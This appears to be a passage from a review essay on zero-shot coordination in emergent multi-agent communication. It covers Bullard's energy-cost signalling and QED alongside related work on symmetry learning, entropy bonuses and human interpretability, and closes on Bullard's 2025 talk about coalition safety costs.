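A more recent result suggests a way to avoid looking for symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied large entropy bonuses, which reward agents for keeping their choices random. They proved that when the bonus is above some threshold, agents that follow the exact gradient always reach the same policy, wherever they start. The proof covers policies stored as tables, like those in the QED experiments. In the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45.

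Unfortunately, the theorem also rules out stable communication above the threshold in a version of Bullard's game where the agents earn a point for a correct answer and incur a penalty for each message. Suppose the sender ignores the intent and favours messages with small penalties. The receiver can learn nothing from these messages, so its best response is the same after every one. The sender then has no reason to connect messages with intents. Neither agent has an incentive to change, however large the entropy bonus is. Since the theorem allows only one stable outcome above the threshold, it must be this one. If each agent then always made its most likely choice, the sender would always use the message with the smallest penalty and the receiver would always guess intent 1, for a score of 0.44.

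Forkel and colleagues found a similar limit in a toy game in which one player can give up points to show the other whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. When this took 3 points, agents with a large bonus learned to reveal the pet. When it took 8, they settled for a small safe reward, although revealing the pet would still have earned them more. A smaller bonus might still help in the message game, but the theorem offers no guarantee below the threshold.

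## How were the papers received, and what do they say about working with people?

Bullard and colleagues presented the robot-arm paper as a poster at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Bullard and Foerster were also among the ten organisers of a workshop that year on the same problem, *Talking to Strangers* (Ossenkopf, Filos and colleagues). The organisers planned a tournament in which groups of participants would have an hour to write a bot, which would then play a communication game with other groups' bots. Different people would design the bots, whereas the robot arms were all runs of one program. The game would also have repeated rounds, so a bot could learn about its partner as it played.

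Three later papers cite both of Bullard's but take a different approach. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, briefly mention Bullard's papers as work on environments that encourage communication with strangers. Their own method changes the form of the messages instead. Agents usually choose from a list of unrelated symbols, but here they learn to place their symbols in a continuous space, where similar messages can have similar meanings.

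Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) only list the two papers among examples of agents that communicate to do a shared task, in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They penalise agents for the number of bits their messages carry, and find that this produces colour vocabularies much like those of human languages. This penalty can't replace Bullard's energy cost, because it affects how finely a code divides up the colours but not which signal goes with which colour. Two agents could divide the colours identically and still misunderstand each other.

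Cope and McBurney cite the 2021 paper to support the point that any reshuffling of a learned code is equally likely to appear in another training run. That is true of cheap talk, but Bullard's energy cost is meant to change it. Cope and McBurney don't cite the paper for this solution. They list the 2020 paper among attempts at zero-shot coordination, then argue that the zero-shot setting is often harder than it needs to be.

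Strangers can also work out a code after they meet. In Cope and Schoots's *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), a teacher and a student look at the same series of objects while the teacher sends a message for each. The teacher then has to name an object that the student can't see. One version of the method relabels all the messages at random in each training episode, so a memorised code is useless and the student has to learn from the demonstration. Another version changes individual messages at random, so the teacher has to keep track of the changes too. Both improved communication with strangers. Relabelling every message in Bullard's game would leave the agents unable to communicate, because her senders get no chance to demonstrate their code.

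### Learning symmetries without a common pool

*Expected Return Symmetries*, by Muglich and colleagues, is the closest of these works to QED, and Foerster is an author of both. Muglich and colleagues look for any relabelling that turns the best policies into others that score equally well, not just relabellings that leave every rule unchanged. In one of their examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn a point immediately if both choose 0, or a step later if both choose 1. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the rules but not the total score, so strangers can still settle on different choices and fail.

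In the card game Hanabi, each agent first trains six policies in self-play and freezes them. It then picks 64 random swaps of two actions and, for each swap, trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well. It keeps the 11 best relabellings, trains five new policies on them with other-play, and enters the highest-scoring one. Agents share no policies or relabellings before the test, whereas the pairs trained with QED all used the same list of classes.

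The table gives scores out of 25 for groups of five agents.

| Training method | Own partner | Strangers, mean | Strangers, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with the 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The known symmetries are the ways of renaming the game's five colours. The learned relabellings did much better than these, which suggests that agents also fall into incompatible habits that have nothing to do with colour. Relabelling isn't the only remedy, since Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 in two-player Hanabi just by giving agents a larger bonus for random choices.

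The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. The average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own partner fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents did much worse with their own partners.

The method has a better way than QED to reject a false symmetry, because it tests each relabelling by the score it produces. A swap between two rare intents in Bullard's game could still pass this test, because it barely changes the score. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the policies from which an agent learns its symmetries, and Bullard and colleagues gave much the same warning about QED.

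Both groups also claim to be first at something similar. Bullard and colleagues call QED the first successful zero-shot method that can discover symmetries directly from interacting with the environment. Muglich and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first symmetry-based method to improve zero-shot coordination without privileged information about the environment. They cite neither Bullard paper. Their claim may be defensible on a narrow reading, because the QED experiments calculate exact gradients, which requires full knowledge of the game's probabilities and costs. But QED had used differences between trained policies to find symmetries four years earlier, and Muglich and colleagues should have discussed it.

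Relabelling may not be enough in more complicated tasks. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained a simulated flying observer to tell a ground vehicle which of four sectors contained its goal. Across 25 training runs, the average success rate was 0.980 with the original partner and 0.144 with a partner from another run. Their best translation between the codes closed at most 23 per cent of this gap. It should have closed all of it if the codes had differed only in which symbol stood for which sector. QED's networks are simple tables that use one message at a time, so its experiments could not reveal differences beyond labelling.

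### Drawing instead of gesturing

Kim gives strangers something else in common, how the things they are talking about look. A sender looks at a picture and draws 20 straight lines, and a receiver uses the drawing to choose among ten pictures. The two see different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens, so copying exact details would not be enough.

Kim trained 16 separate groups at each group size. For handwritten digits, training stopped when members of a group understood one another 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy between groups was 0.229 when each "group" was a single agent drawing for itself and 0.898 with 256 agents per group, against 0.1 for guessing. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the target within groups was 60 per cent, and accuracy between groups rose from 0.157 to 0.460 with 64 agents per group.

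An agent with many partners can't rely on one partner's peculiarities. Kim found that drawings varied more within larger groups but differed less between groups. Larger groups' drawings also looked more like reference sketches that a program had made purely to resemble the pictures. Training one sender with many receivers, or one receiver with many senders, helped much less than using many of both. Total training grew roughly in proportion to group size, even though the number of possible pairs grew with its square.

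Kim describes this as the first high-fidelity communication between independently trained populations, again as far as Kim knows, and does not cite Bullard. Bullard's results make the claim debatable. In the ten-message game, the best self-play pairs scored 0.96 with partners they hadn't trained with, without sharing any classes. But they had only five intents to convey, and the robot arms failed in direct cross-play.

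These methods all need strangers to have something in common, but they differ in what it is.

| Source | What strangers need in common | When the method would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bullard and colleagues | The effort of each message and the frequency of each intent | Their bodies or needs differ |
| Muglich and colleagues | The same game and the same way of learning | Their policies reveal different symmetries |
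| Kim | The same kinds of pictures and drawing tools | The meaning has no visible form |
| Cope and Schoots | Time for a demonstration | The message has to work the first time |

Resemblance can distinguish two equally common things, which the energy scheme cannot do. "Yes" and "wait" don't look like anything, but the energy scheme can still use how often they occur. A machine could use both cues, drawing what it can and using effort to signal the rest.

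### Would the energy code suit people?

Both of Bullard's papers name people as future partners for artificial agents, though every sender and receiver in their experiments is artificial. In 2020, Bullard and colleagues wrote that machines would need to use and interpret body language, for example when a self-driving car decides whether it is safe to cross an intersection. In 2021, they described QED as a step towards machines that can coordinate with humans.

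The idea could plausibly carry over to people. Moving takes effort for people as well as robots, and in almost any job some messages are much more common than others. Someone working beside a robot might signal "carry on" a hundred times a day and "go back two steps" once. If both prefer an easy gesture for the common message, they might understand each other without agreeing on the gestures first.

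But a person's effort differs from the robot arm's. The arm's energy penalty covers only changes in speed, so the arm can hold a position without penalty, while a person who holds out an arm soon gets tired. The arm's joints also have no limits, so a gesture that is easy for it might be impossible for a person. Bullard's argument requires both sides to rank the messages by effort in the same order, and nobody has shown that a person and a robot would.

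A human observer would also have to notice effort, which the artificial observer mostly failed to do from the motion alone. People have bodies and may be better at judging effort by eye, but they would still find it difficult to tell ten levels apart from a single gesture.

How often an intent occurs also doesn't show how important it is. The scheme gives the most effortful gestures to the rarest intents, which might include "stop." Independently trained senders are most likely to rank these rare intents in different orders. An effortful gesture could be easier to notice, but the training objective penalizes a missed warning no more than any other mistake. A designer could raise the penalty for dangerous mistakes, but strangers would then need to agree on those penalties too.

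The biggest difference is that people already share ways of communicating, such as nodding, pointing and speaking. A person who sees a robot wave will probably take it as a greeting, however little energy the wave used. Bullard and colleagues assume that strangers have no common names for anything, which simplifies the problem but leaves out the shared conventions that would help most in working with people. In Cope and McBurney's example, passers-by in London who stop to help an injured person can work together immediately because they speak English.

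### What happened when people took part

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues tested whether people could interpret agents' messages. Their agents learned to communicate about ten kinds of pictures, six of animals and four of vehicles. The agents got full reward for a correct answer, three-quarters for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle. This encouraged them to use similar messages for similar things.

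The researchers showed participants a chart with eight of the ten messages as labelled points. They then added one of the other two messages as an unlabelled point and asked which of two pictures it meant. Participants chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average covers five separately trained models, with about 300 responses for each.

This is evidence that people can interpret an artificial message they have never seen, but it is an easier test than Bullard's. The participants had labels for eight messages from the same sender and had to choose between an animal and a vehicle, so they only needed to see which cluster the new point was closer to. Labels would help less with an energy code, where neighbouring messages are used about equally often but don't have similar meanings, so knowing the gestures for "yes" and "turn left" would not tell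 someone what the gesture between them means.

Tucker and colleagues also tested agents on descriptions written by people. The agents had learned from 100 labelled examples and used a language model to turn each description into a point in their message space. They chose the right picture 70 per cent of the time for familiar kinds of pictures and 56 per cent of the time for two kinds left out of training, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The designers had given these agents a link to human language, which Bullard's agents do not have.

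Cope and McBurney likewise report an agent that learned to communicate with a human to solve a task. It developed a code in self-play, then used recorded examples to learn a translation between that code and the human's. Strouse and colleagues' cooking agent, which played with 114 people, needed no human data for training. However, players in the cooking game can watch each other work and adjust, so they do not have to decode an unfamiliar signal.

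Success between agents that have not trained together is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work with people. Muglich and colleagues call zero-shot coordination a key benchmark for human-AI coordination, but their experiments in Hanabi and Overcooked V2 pair agents only with other agents. In Kim's work, agents from separate groups could read each other's digits about 90 per cent of the time, yet Kim found that the drawings remained highly abstract to the human eye, even in the largest groups.

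### Bullard's 2025 talk

Bullard approached cooperation differently in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025), a short talk published that April. She does not mention the signalling papers, and her proposed framework contains no messages. She starts by saying that people usually define artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as humans at most tasks) in terms of a single agent. But groups can do things that none of their members can, as when ants form a bridge for other ants or immune cells attack a cancer cell together. She asks how to align such a group when its members have different skills and may have several objectives.

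She suggests cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide agents into groups and what each group can achieve. In a coalitional skill game, a team can do a task if its members together have all the skills the task requires, and the team's value depends on the tasks it can do.

For example, suppose agents A and C have skill 1, B has skill 2, and D has skills 2 and 3. One task requires skills 1 and 2 and is worth 3 points, while another requires skill 3 and is worth 1 point. Each team earns points for every task it can do. Working alone, the agents earn 1 point in total, because only D can do anything. As one team they earn 4. Split into A with B and C with D, they earn 3 + 4 = 7, because both teams can do the first task. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the talk.)

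Bullard proposes adding a safety cost and weighing it against the value of the tasks. If putting D in a team with anyone else had a safety cost of 5 points, the best arrangement would be to leave D alone and pair A with B, for a total of 4. The calculation is simple once someone has estimated the danger of each team, but Bullard does not explain in the talk how to do that. The danger could be especially hard to estimate when it comes from abilities that appear only when agents work together.
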